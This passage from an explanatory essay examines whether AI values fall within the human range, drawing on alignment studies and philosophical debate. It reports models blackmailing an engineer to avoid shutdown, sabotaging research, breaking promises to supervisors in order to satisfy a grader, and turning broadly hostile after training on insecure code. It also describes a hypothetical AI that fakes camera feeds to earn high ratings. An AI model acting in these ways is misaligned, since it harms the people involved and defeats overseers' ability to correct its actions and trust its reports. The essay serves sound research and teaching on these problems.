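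Other errors would stay the same however many people played. Women made up 78% of the White players but only 52% of the Latino players. Suppose that men of any background gave away 0.10 more onions per soup than women. The imbalance alone would then make Latino players look more generous by 0.026 (0.26 × 0.10), and recruiting thousands more people in the same way would not help. If b is the systematic error, the typical total error is

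√(b² + σ²/n).

With σ = 0.28 and b = 0.03, the total error is 0.041 after 100 examples and 0.030 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by only about a quarter.

Systematic error can also come from the learner. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analysed a student who judges a new action by its similarity to actions that a teacher has already scored. In the simplest case, with two scored actions, the student's estimate is

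c(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + k),

where y₁ and y₂ are the teacher's scores, c is how similar the new action seems to each of the two, and k is how similar they seem to each other. Suppose that stealing sweets and stealing a toy both score −3, and k is 0.5. Someone who finds reading another person's diary fairly similar to stealing (c = 0.75) will also give it −3. A student who sees less similarity (c = 0.25) will give it only −1, despite having learned both of the teacher's scores perfectly. More examples of theft would do little to correct this, but one example about a diary could.

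Wynn and colleagues trained machine-learning systems on people's moral judgments of short descriptions of actions. Systems whose similarity judgments were closer to humans' made fewer harmful choices while learning and judged new actions better. This fits Quine's point that learners need a sense of similarity before they can learn anything from examples.

### Which examples carry over

Language models probably acquired much of this sense of similarity from human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says training on human data produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". But a model that understands a value may still not act on it.

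In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported tests that put language models, including its own model Claude, in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working through a company's emails learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced Claude's failures mainly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, while in the tests the model worked on its own with tools such as email. They think Claude treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name.

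They then tried to correct an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with different kinds of examples. The table shows its average rate of bad behavior across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training examples | Tokens | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
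| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. These examples worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also had the lowest rate of misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on material that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits. Anthropic had used such material to train its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

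The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of bad conduct was 19%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Although the stories were not about blackmail, this training cut the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

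Explanations probably help because they show which values an example is meant to teach. An AI that leaves the engineer's affair alone might care about honesty and privacy, or it might just have a habit of ignoring personal emails. Only the first would stop it from falsifying a report. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways. Their tests cover only a few fictional situations.

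Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how much the learner's prior matters. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a description of how the model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different descriptions, and then on identical examples, could end up with different values. The difference between the documents was deliberate, but developers could also create such differences without noticing, since nobody has read everything a language model learns from.

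Researchers disagree about how well such training usually carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment in a statement of research plans, but it comes from a team at Anthropic that investigates Claude's failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents designed training against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Both assessments could be right, because researchers already understood these ten failures well enough to build tests for them, while Lindsey is concerned with Claude's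 character more broadly.

### Bad conduct that spreads

A model can also generalize too broadly from its training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect of the training emergent misalignment.

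In a control experiment, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the model trained on these examples did not become hostile. The effect of training therefore depended on what the code suggested about the assistant.

A learner who followed the size principle would have learned only the narrowest rule that fitted, which was to write insecure code. Later work suggests two reasons why the models went further. The first is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from human writing, and secretly harmful code is what a malicious character would write. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they linked to toxic characters, and they could strengthen or weaken the bad conduct by changing that pattern. In Anthropic's similar *persona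 selection model*, AI assistants show human-like behaviour without developers having to instil it. The second reason is that a model can fit such examples with a smaller change to its network by becoming harmful in general than by becoming harmful in one area only, as Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found.

The children in Bandura's experiment who copied an adult's attacks on a doll generalised much less than AI systems trained on thousands of examples, but the comparison is loose because the children had watched one adult for only a few minutes.

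The error in Betley's experiment was systematic because every example was wrong in the same way. For the same amount of training, a model trained on 6,000 different examples became more hostile than one trained repeatedly on 500. The OpenAI researchers reversed the error fairly easily, restoring normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples. But developers would first have to notice the problem, which is harder if the bad examples make up a small part of a large collection.

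### Learning to please the grader

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automated grader scores each attempt. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were seeking reward by changing what they believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these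 preferences swapped. Telling the models what the grader rewarded would have been less reliable, because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test.

A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap for a behaviour f as

gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f and leadership opposes it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and leadership wants it.

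A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The gap also tended to grow over training in low-stakes tests of programming style, though not equally in every test. The models' readiness to side with users over leadership, or the reverse, changed much less.

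The researchers checked their measure on models whose aims they already knew. They trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, each model had its largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. A fourth model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests, had a gap of 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

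These versions of o3 were never products, and safety training might have changed the results. But Højmark and colleagues explain why such training may fail to remove the problem. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns as much reward as one that shares its developers' aims, so the training does not favour the second. Adding more varied tasks does not change this if the model can predict what the grader will reward on those tasks too. This problem comes from the reward, and it grew as training continued.

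People also respond to approval. In the experiment by House and colleagues, children's odds of sharing were more than ten times as high after an adult called sharing right as after an adult called it wrong. The odds of breaking the promise differed between the two sets of documents by a factor of nearly 70 for the late version of o3 and about 2 for the early version. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison. The children also heard from only one authority, while the models followed the grader against their developers' wishes.

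### Whether more data shrinks divergence

More data reduces the kind of error that comes from watching too few people play a game. Language models learn from so much text that this error is probably small for common values, though it may still be large for the values of small or seldom recorded groups. The larger errors in these experiments came from what the training left out, what it rewarded, and the model's prior assumptions. Grace's expectation therefore holds only if the new data includes cases where the intended value and the mistaken one lead to different choices.

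Developers can check whether they have met this condition by training the same model on increasing amounts of data. If four times as much data halves the error, the error is mostly random, but if the error levels off, the remaining error is systematic. They have to measure the error in situations unlike the training data, or the result can be misleading. Judging by the blackmail test alone, Sonnet 4.5's divergence would have seemed almost gone, but audits of other situations still found a good deal of misbehaviour.

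None of these experiments measures an AI system and people on the same scale, so they cannot show whether the remaining divergence is as small as the differences between people. A single number also may not describe that divergence well. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time under one belief about its grader and 13% under the other. An estimate of its d would therefore depend on what it believed about the grader when measured, and its d could change after release if that belief changed.

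## How AI values compare with the human range

Several studies have put language models and people on the same scale, but not all of them measured the same thing. Some tested whether models can predict what people value, while others looked at the values models state, the values they act on, or whether their answers vary as much as people's do. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest, so the results can seem to conflict. In one study, a model came closer to the average American's judgment of everyday behaviour than any of 555 Americans did. In another, most models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other.

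### Predicting the average judgment

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as reading in church or flirting at a job interview. Each of 555 American participants had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and averaged its answers. These estimates had an average error of 0.68 points, smaller than any participant's. Because participants could give only whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the estimates, and GPT-4.5 was still more accurate than 99.6% of participants. With the same rounding, later models beat between 96% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of participants.

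However, GPT-4.5 was predicting an average, while the participants were giving their own views. Suppose half of a group rates kissing at the movies 2 and the other half rates it 8. The average is 5, a rating nobody gave, so a model that answers 5 makes no error, while each person is off by 3 despite reporting their own opinion perfectly. Haggstrom (2025) notes in *LLM knowledge of social norms* that good performance here means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgment. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly estimating a shared standard, not expressing a taste. This is plausible for fighting at a job interview, but less so for behaviour that people disagree about.

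*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, compared six models with 320 people on the same task of estimating the average American rating. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as though each behaviour had to be simply right or wrong. Models also seem good at noticing moral issues. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* reports that they rank, on average, in the top quarter of human annotators at spotting moral content in texts, and that they miss much less of it than people do.

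### Errors that models share

When one model misjudged a scenario, the others tended to misjudge it in the same direction. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all rated reading in church as less appropriate than Americans do, perhaps because they interpreted this as reading a novel instead of a hymn book. All four models overrated the appropriateness of kissing at the movies, which may be more acceptable in films than in real cinemas. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. A small part of this correlation arises because the researchers compared every model with the same survey averages, which have sampling errors of about 0.3 points, but those errors alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

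Shared errors limit what anyone can gain by consulting several models. If n estimators each have a typical error σ, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When the correlation between models' errors is ρ = 0.49, averaging four models reduces the error by about 21%, and averaging any number of similar models cannot reduce it by more than 30%. If people's errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging four people reduces the error by 50%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by 90%.

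In the follow-up study, averaging the models' estimates helped little, while averaging people's estimates helped a great deal because each person made different mistakes. Combining people and models worked better than using either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* reports a similar result for biases. Groups of models reduced them but did not eliminate them, while human and mixed groups reduced them to non-significant levels. Models may share errors because they learn from much the same text, although none of these studies tested that explanation.

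### Predicting how societies differ

Models are much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate the average ratings from the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies. The models put the differences between societies at less than half their real size and often failed to identify which societies were stricter. For each scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the measured averages was only 0.23 to 0.33 on average.

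Obvious cases, such as shouting at a funeral, help a model predict one country's norms but don't help it tell societies apart. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about how cultures differ on kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language helped slightly, but no model recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

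When the researchers named no society, the models gave answers that were closest, or second closest, to their own estimates for the United States, but not especially close to Americans' actual answers. The survey's reliance on students probably doesn't explain the poor results, because students and full samples gave nearly identical averages. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a separate study, which found that models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other cultures.

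### The values that models state

A model can predict a norm without being committed to it, so researchers also ask models about their own values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Each model answered 242 survey questions against 625 imagined backgrounds that varied in economic pressure, social rank and other factors. Five language models voted on which of Schwartz's ten values each question concerned, and the researchers used these labels to turn the answers into a score for each value.

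They treated each model and each country as a cloud of points, with an average μ and a spread Σ, and measured the distance W between two clouds by

W² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

The squared distance has two parts. The first compares the averages, and the second compares the spreads and is zero when the clouds have the same shape and size. The largest distance between two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from their nearest country, and about 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages.

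The models could still be within the human range, because countries differ from one another much less than individuals do. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the survey's respondents into five types. The centre of the rarest type, which includes 10.5% of respondents, is 0.691 from the worldwide average. Six of the 22 models in the paper's main table are closer to the average than that, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.643. Others are much further away, such as GPT-5 at 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505.

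The paper describes the models as both at the edge of the human range and outside it. It also places the rarest human type outside the natural range of human values, although one in ten respondents belongs to that type. These descriptions rest partly on two-dimensional maps of the ten scores, and such maps distort distances. A better test would be to count how many respondents lie as far from the average as a given model does, in roughly the same direction. The model would be at the edge of the range if a few hundred of the 95,000 did, and outside it if none did.

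The researchers' method of turning answers into values has a more basic problem. For instance, all five labelling models linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, when the obvious choice is benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one is close to. The resulting scores rank power second among the values of people worldwide, although it came last in Schwartz's own surveys. This error makes the method a doubtful guide to how far models are from people. The human respondents also answered without any of the 625 backgrounds, which may account for some of the distance between them and the models.

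### Choosing between values

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 Americans one of Schwartz's questionnaires, then had them choose between responses to real problems. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write responses that each reflected one of Schwartz's ten values. In one request, a separated parent is upset that the father of their three-year-old is taking the boy to his new partner's house without discussing it first. The parent could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about their agreement, concentrate on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family values they had agreed to uphold. Each person answered about 107 of the 15,000 questions, while nine of the models answered all of them and the other model answered 10%.

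Models and people favoured nearly the same values on average, with profiles that correlated at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the choices. But the models resembled each other far more than the people did. The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, whether the models came from American or Chinese companies. For any two people, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Some of this contrast arises because the people answered far fewer questions than the models. Each value gets about 10% of a person's choices on average. Chance alone would typically shift that share by about 3 percentage points in a person's 107 answers (√(0.1 × 0.9/107) ≈ 0.029), but by only about a quarter of a point in a model's 15,000. If the real shares of the ten values typically differ from 10% by 5 points, two people with identical values would correlate at only about 0.74 (5²/(5² + 3²) ≈ 0.74),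 and two identical models at almost exactly 1. Chance can't easily produce strongly negative correlations, so the people did differ much more than the models, though the raw correlations exaggerate the difference.

Models could match the average person so closely here and lie so far from every country in the other study partly because a correlation doesn't measure how extreme a profile is. If people rate three values 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is 1, even though the model is far from the people on two of the three. Huang and colleagues report this kind of difference in their models, which ranked the values much as people did but gave more extreme scores.

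The two studies also disagree about what the models value. Both tested GPT-4o and Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Zhang and colleagues list stimulation as the leading value of each. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the models put self-direction, universalism and benevolence first, and most showed little preference for stimulation. The questionnaire is the more trustworthy measure because psychologists designed and tested it to measure values. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models state priorities similar to the average person's, but only weak evidence about how far the strength of those priorities departs from the human range.

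### From stated values to action

Stated values were a poor guide to choices for both people and models. Questionnaire and choice profiles correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. The human figure compares the average profiles of 47 people, so it does not measure how consistent each person was. Inability to recognise a value was seldom why the models failed. When the researchers asked four of them to pick the response that best reflected a particular value, they were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds that value.

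Choosing a response to a stranger's problem is different from acting on a value, because neither the people nor the models had to give anything up. The Boston children who said they should share their stickers, then kept most of them, would have lost stickers by sharing. The tests in which models could blackmail an engineer or break a promise to a supervisor come closer to measuring action, but the researchers did not run the same tests on people, so there is no good estimate of how often people in the same position would have behaved as badly.

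### Matching the spread of human views

Even if models resemble the average person, people who ask them for advice may get a narrower range of views than other people would give. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, about 32 commenters had judged each dilemma. The researchers queried each model as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the proportions of human and model judgments that the behaviour was acceptable. The average difference was about 25 percentage points for the best single models, and 22 points when several models took turns answering.

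The gap between the models' verdicts and people's was small when people nearly all agreed, but rose to about 34 percentage points for the GPT models when people were evenly divided. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. A model that always gives the majority verdict will be off by 5 points if 95% of people agree, but by 48 points if 52% do. A test made up mainly of cases on which most people agree would therefore understate the gap.

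Models also gave less varied reasons. Russo and colleagues grouped the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models appealed to common human values, but much more often. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Another language model picked out the values in these explanations, which may exaggerate the difference. A commenter who writes "your poor sister" appeals to compassion without naming it, while a model is more likely to use the word. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found signs of such an effect in the morals that people and models drew from stories. As a labeller, GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's values in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' morals. Gemini found none in 4.8% and 0.1%. Both labellers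 found values more often in the models' morals, but the gap in percentage points was much larger with GPT-4o.

The human figures also pool thousands of commenters. A single person would probably repeat a few favourite values too, so one model's narrow range is a fault only if the model is supposed to represent a population. Differences between models are a closer parallel to human variation, and the results there are clearer. The ten models that answered the Reddit questions came from ten companies in two countries, and their choices varied far less than those of 47 people from one country.

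Developers can create some variety by telling a model what sort of person to be. Russo and colleagues found that assigning ages and genders did not help, but that supplying values people often mention in similar dilemmas improved agreement with human judgments by 64.3%. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of Schwartz's values. The answers reproduced much of the human pattern of which values go together and which conflict, with a similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The best results came from mixing these imagined people in the proportions found among humans and, for the 53% of people who have no single dominant value, letting the model answer without instructions.

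This shows that models have learned a good deal about how people differ. But the researchers specified the differences in their instructions, and the similarity score measures how values relate to one another, not whether the answers vary as widely as people's. Without such instructions, models tend to give moderate answers. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that when models estimate how people react to someone breaking a norm, their estimates cluster around moderate values instead of covering the range of human reactions.

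### How close to the average is close enough

A language model learns from a great many people, so its distance from the average person offers a rough way to test Grace's second step. Suppose that a typical person lies a distance σ from the average. Two people chosen at random then typically lie √2σ, or about 1.41σ, apart. A model at a distance b from the average typically lies

√(σ² + b²)

from a randomly chosen person. If the model sits exactly at the average (b = 0), this distance is σ, so the model is closer to most people than they are to one another. The model reaches the usual distance between two people when b = σ.

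The limit is stricter if the model is compared with a child and the people who raised that child, a comparison closer to what Grace's d measures. If the values of parents and children correlate at 0.3, as views on prayer in schools did in Jennings and Niemi's survey, they typically lie √1.4σ, or about 1.18σ, apart. The model then has to stay within √0.4σ, or about 0.63σ, of the average.

Closed models such as GPT-5 fail both tests on the scores from Zhang and colleagues. Their average distance from the worldwide human average is 0.984. The paper gives a human figure of 0.527 but does not make clear whether this is the distance between two people or between a person and the average. In the first case, these models are twice as far from a typical person as another person would be, and in the second, one and a half times as far. The doubts about how the researchers labelled the questions also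 apply to this estimate. The high correlations in the Reddit study suggest the opposite, but correlations alone are not enough to calculate b.

Even a reliable value of b would not show whether individual departures from the human average cancel out. One person may put too much weight on autonomy and another too little, so their departures partly cancel. Models tend to depart from that average in the same direction, so adding more models of the same kind would not cancel the error.

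## Whether differences within the human range are acceptable in AI

The third step of the argument from human variation is that an AI system is safe to put in charge of something important if its values are as close to people's as people's are to one another. Whether this is true depends on what a difference in values leads to when someone with great power acts on it.

### Grace's case

Many arguments that advanced AI will end badly assume that nobody can give a system exactly the right values. Grace answers that human values span a range, since people would probably still disagree somewhat after thinking for as long as they liked. Even without AI, other people's values would mostly shape the distant future, so Grace expects a system with values inside that range to do no worse.

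You could still lose a great deal if your ideal future is vastly better, by your standards, than anyone else's and the AI takes away influence you would otherwise have had. Suppose you rate a future built on your values at 100 and one built on anybody else's at 1. If you would have shaped a hundredth of the future, its expected value to you would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. An AI with somebody else's values would reduce that to 1, about half as much. Grace doubts that both conditions hold, and adds that anyone for whom they do has more general problems than AI.

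A single person's values may also span a range. Someone who spends years working out what matters might reach different conclusions depending on which books they read first or whom they argued with. An AI system whose values differ slightly from that person's might therefore have values the person could have reached under different influences.

This region lies within a larger one, which contains all the values that incentives can keep from causing serious harm. Even very cruel people do nothing terrible most of the time, because they would lose more than they gained. Grace accepts that incentives can probably restrain a narrower range of values in a very capable AI, which has less to fear from the police or from rivals. Critics expect the larger region to vanish eventually, because people will keep building more capable systems until one could overpower everybody. That may depend on whether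 AI systems restrain one another or work together against people.

Grace also expects learning to produce mild errors. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person who writes down human values from memory may forget something essential, while a system that learns them from a lot of data should get everything roughly right. Grace cannot think of a slight difference in values that would be disastrous. For example, an AI that valued satisfaction a little too much compared with joy does not seem likely to build a terrible world.

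### Descendants with other values

Grace compares AI systems with other people, while the economist Robin Hanson compares them with our descendants. In his blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours even without AI. Some people alive today may live long enough to come into conflict with them, and will have less power than they do.

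*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) compares changes in AI values with changes in human values to dispute a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that training reveals little about what an AI will want once it is powerful, just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would love ice cream or have sex with contraception. Hanson replies that selection and culture change people too, so the same reasoning would imply that our descendants will value nothing worthwhile and kill anyone weaker than themselves. He takes this as a sign that the argument proves too much, and he especially doubts that past training predicts nothing.

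One reader, Falk Lieder, agreed that such surprises are partly predictable. A brain with limited capacity recognises good food by a few features, such as sweetness, so a new product with those features can set off the same response. Another reader pointed out that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasteries in this way.

People who fear AI more than they fear their descendants usually argue that AI will bring change faster, or that descendants will still have human nature. Hanson does not see why faster change should be worse, and thinks that culture makes people's desires quite pliable. But if nearly everyone inherits the drives that produce sympathy and the wish for approval, descendants with very different customs would still share some of what people value today, while an AI system might share none of it.

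It is also unclear how much human values have changed so far. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts that Grace asked Hanson this, and Hanson pointed to gender, family, work and religion. Some of those changes may be in means rather than values. A couple who had eight children so that someone would look after them in old age could have valued security as much as a couple with one child and two pensions.

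Hanson thinks long-term change has probably been for the better, although most people would have voted against it if they had seen it coming. But we judge past change by the values it gave us, so we would probably approve of it however it had turned out. If Hanson is right that AI and cultural change are similar, someone could also conclude that both are dangerous. The similarity is a reason to treat them alike, but it does not show that either is acceptable.

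### The fragility of value

Grace's comparison with faces is a reply to Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He has no objection to a future full of strange beings whose pleasures no human could understand, but he expects most other goals to produce something dull.

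For example, an AI might have almost every human value except a dislike of repetition. It would find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether the discovery or the friend was real, and so live in an illusion forever. An AI that placed no value on consciousness might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of several human values would make the future worthless, but he does not think this is true of every human value.

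Yudkowsky argues that a system, however intelligent, would see endless repetition as pointless only if it already cared about novelty. It also would not come to care about novelty just because trying new things is useful. A system pursuing a high score will explore for as long as exploring improves the score, and then repeat the best thing it has found.

Grace objects that in all these cases some part of human values is missing entirely, which reveals little about small errors in every part. Training on a lot of data seems more likely to produce small errors. However, the philosopher Carlsmith notes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that Yudkowsky has sometimes made a claim about small errors too. Yudkowsky expects that if an AI built the future from an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, slightly altering the description would quickly reduce that future's value.

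### Dividing one unit between two goods

How much an error costs depends on how the parts of a person's values combine. Suppose that you have one unit of resources to divide between two goods, x and y, which might be enjoyment and contact with reality, and that you value the result at

V = x^0.45 · y^0.55.

The best division matches the weights, with x = 0.45 and y = 0.55, and gives V ≈ 0.503. An AI with the two weights swapped would choose x = 0.55 and y = 0.45, giving about 0.493, only 2% less. An AI that ignored y would put everything into x, and V would be zero because it is a product and y would be zero.

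Now suppose the goods can replace each other, so that your value is the weighted sum V = 0.45x + 0.55y. The best choice is to put everything into y, for a value of 0.55. An AI with the weights swapped would put everything into x, for a value of 0.45, which is 18% less. An AI that ignored y would also put everything into x.

| The AI's weights on x and y | Your loss if value is a product | Your loss if value is a sum |
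|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 18% |

If your value is a product, Grace and Yudkowsky are both right about the errors they have in mind. For a small error e in the weights, you lose about e²/(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) of the value, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. If the AI leaves a good out, you lose everything. If your value is a sum, leaving a good out is no worse than a swap, but a tiny error can completely change what the AI does. An AI with weights of 0.501 and 0.499 would put everything into x, and reversing those weights would make it put everything into y.

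Even so, two people with those nearly equal weights would hardly mind each other's choices, since each would lose only about 0.4%. Similar values can lead to very different worlds without either person thinking the other's world much worse. Nobody knows which formula is closer to human values. Boredom and contact with reality seem to be more like factors in a product, at least for people who agree with Yudkowsky. Someone choosing between funding parks and funding museums may treat the two more like terms in a sum.

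### Searching for the best option

The example had only two goods and one unit to divide, but a powerful system would search among far more options, including many that nobody has considered. Carlsmith describes the general worry that a slightly wrong standard may agree well with the right one among familiar options, but the two may disagree in the much larger space that a harder search covers. The option that scores highest on the wrong standard might then be no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random.

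Whether a harder search is harmful depends on how well the AI's scores still match yours among the most extreme options. Suppose that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9 everywhere. The best of a million options by the AI's standard will typically score about 4.9 standard deviations above average. By your standard it will score about 4.4 (0.9 × 4.9), so you lose a tenth of what you could have gained but still get an exceptionally good option. If the correlation drops to zero among the most extreme options, the AI's top-scoring option will be only average by your standard, however hard it searches.

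The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks this is true of moral theories. Nearly all of them imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people built them to fit such cases. Alexander compares them to the train lines around San Francisco, which share a track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the region. Taken to the extreme, maximizing pleasure might mean filling the universe with drugged rats, while following a religious theory might mean having people sing hymns inside giant jewels. Supporters of either theory would not consider the other outcome second best.

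Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace in 2022, distinguish between two ways in which an error can be small. Let U be the right standard, U′ the AI's standard, s* the best option by the first and s′ the best by the second. If the two standards never differ by more than ε on any option, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best option, no matter how many options it considers. Jenner and Treutlein accept that such errors may well be harmless.

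They worry more about a standard that is almost perfect in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. Suppose an AI guards a building and learns from people who rate its work by watching the camera feeds. These people will give the same rating to a safe building and to one whose cameras falsely show that it is safe. If one in 100,000 of the AI's options fakes the feeds, a check of 1,000 random options has only a 1% chance of including a fake. A search through a million options is almost certain to find one, and the AI will choose it if faking is easier than protecting the building. Learning perfectly how people would rate any pair of outcomes would not help, because the ratings themselves are wrong. The AI might even know that people would object and do it anyway.

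Jenner and Treutlein think the differences between people are mostly harmless. Hardly anyone, whatever their moral views, would want false pictures of a building that had been robbed. An AI system could therefore match the average person more closely than most people do on ordinary cases, yet still make a mistake that no human would endorse. Strictly speaking, such a system would lie outside the human range, so the third step would not cover it. But the kind of measurements researchers have made so far would place it inside.

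### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Jenner and Treutlein also object to the comparison with faces. Grace's examples came from a website that shows typical outputs of an image generator. Developers train such a generator together with a second network, which judges whether an image is a real photograph. Generating a typical face differs from searching all possible images for the one that the second network scores as most like a face, and the result of that search is not a face at all. An AI system that looks for the plan with the highest score is doing something more like that search.

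Defenders of the comparison answer that developers can instead combine a judge with a model of what images are usually like, which produces recognisable and often excellent results. An AI system could likewise choose plans that score well and also resemble what people have done before. The approach works for faces because a good picture of a face is fairly typical. But curing a disease that nobody has been able to treat might require a very unusual plan, so a system that stayed close to familiar plans would sometimes give up the benefits people wanted from it.

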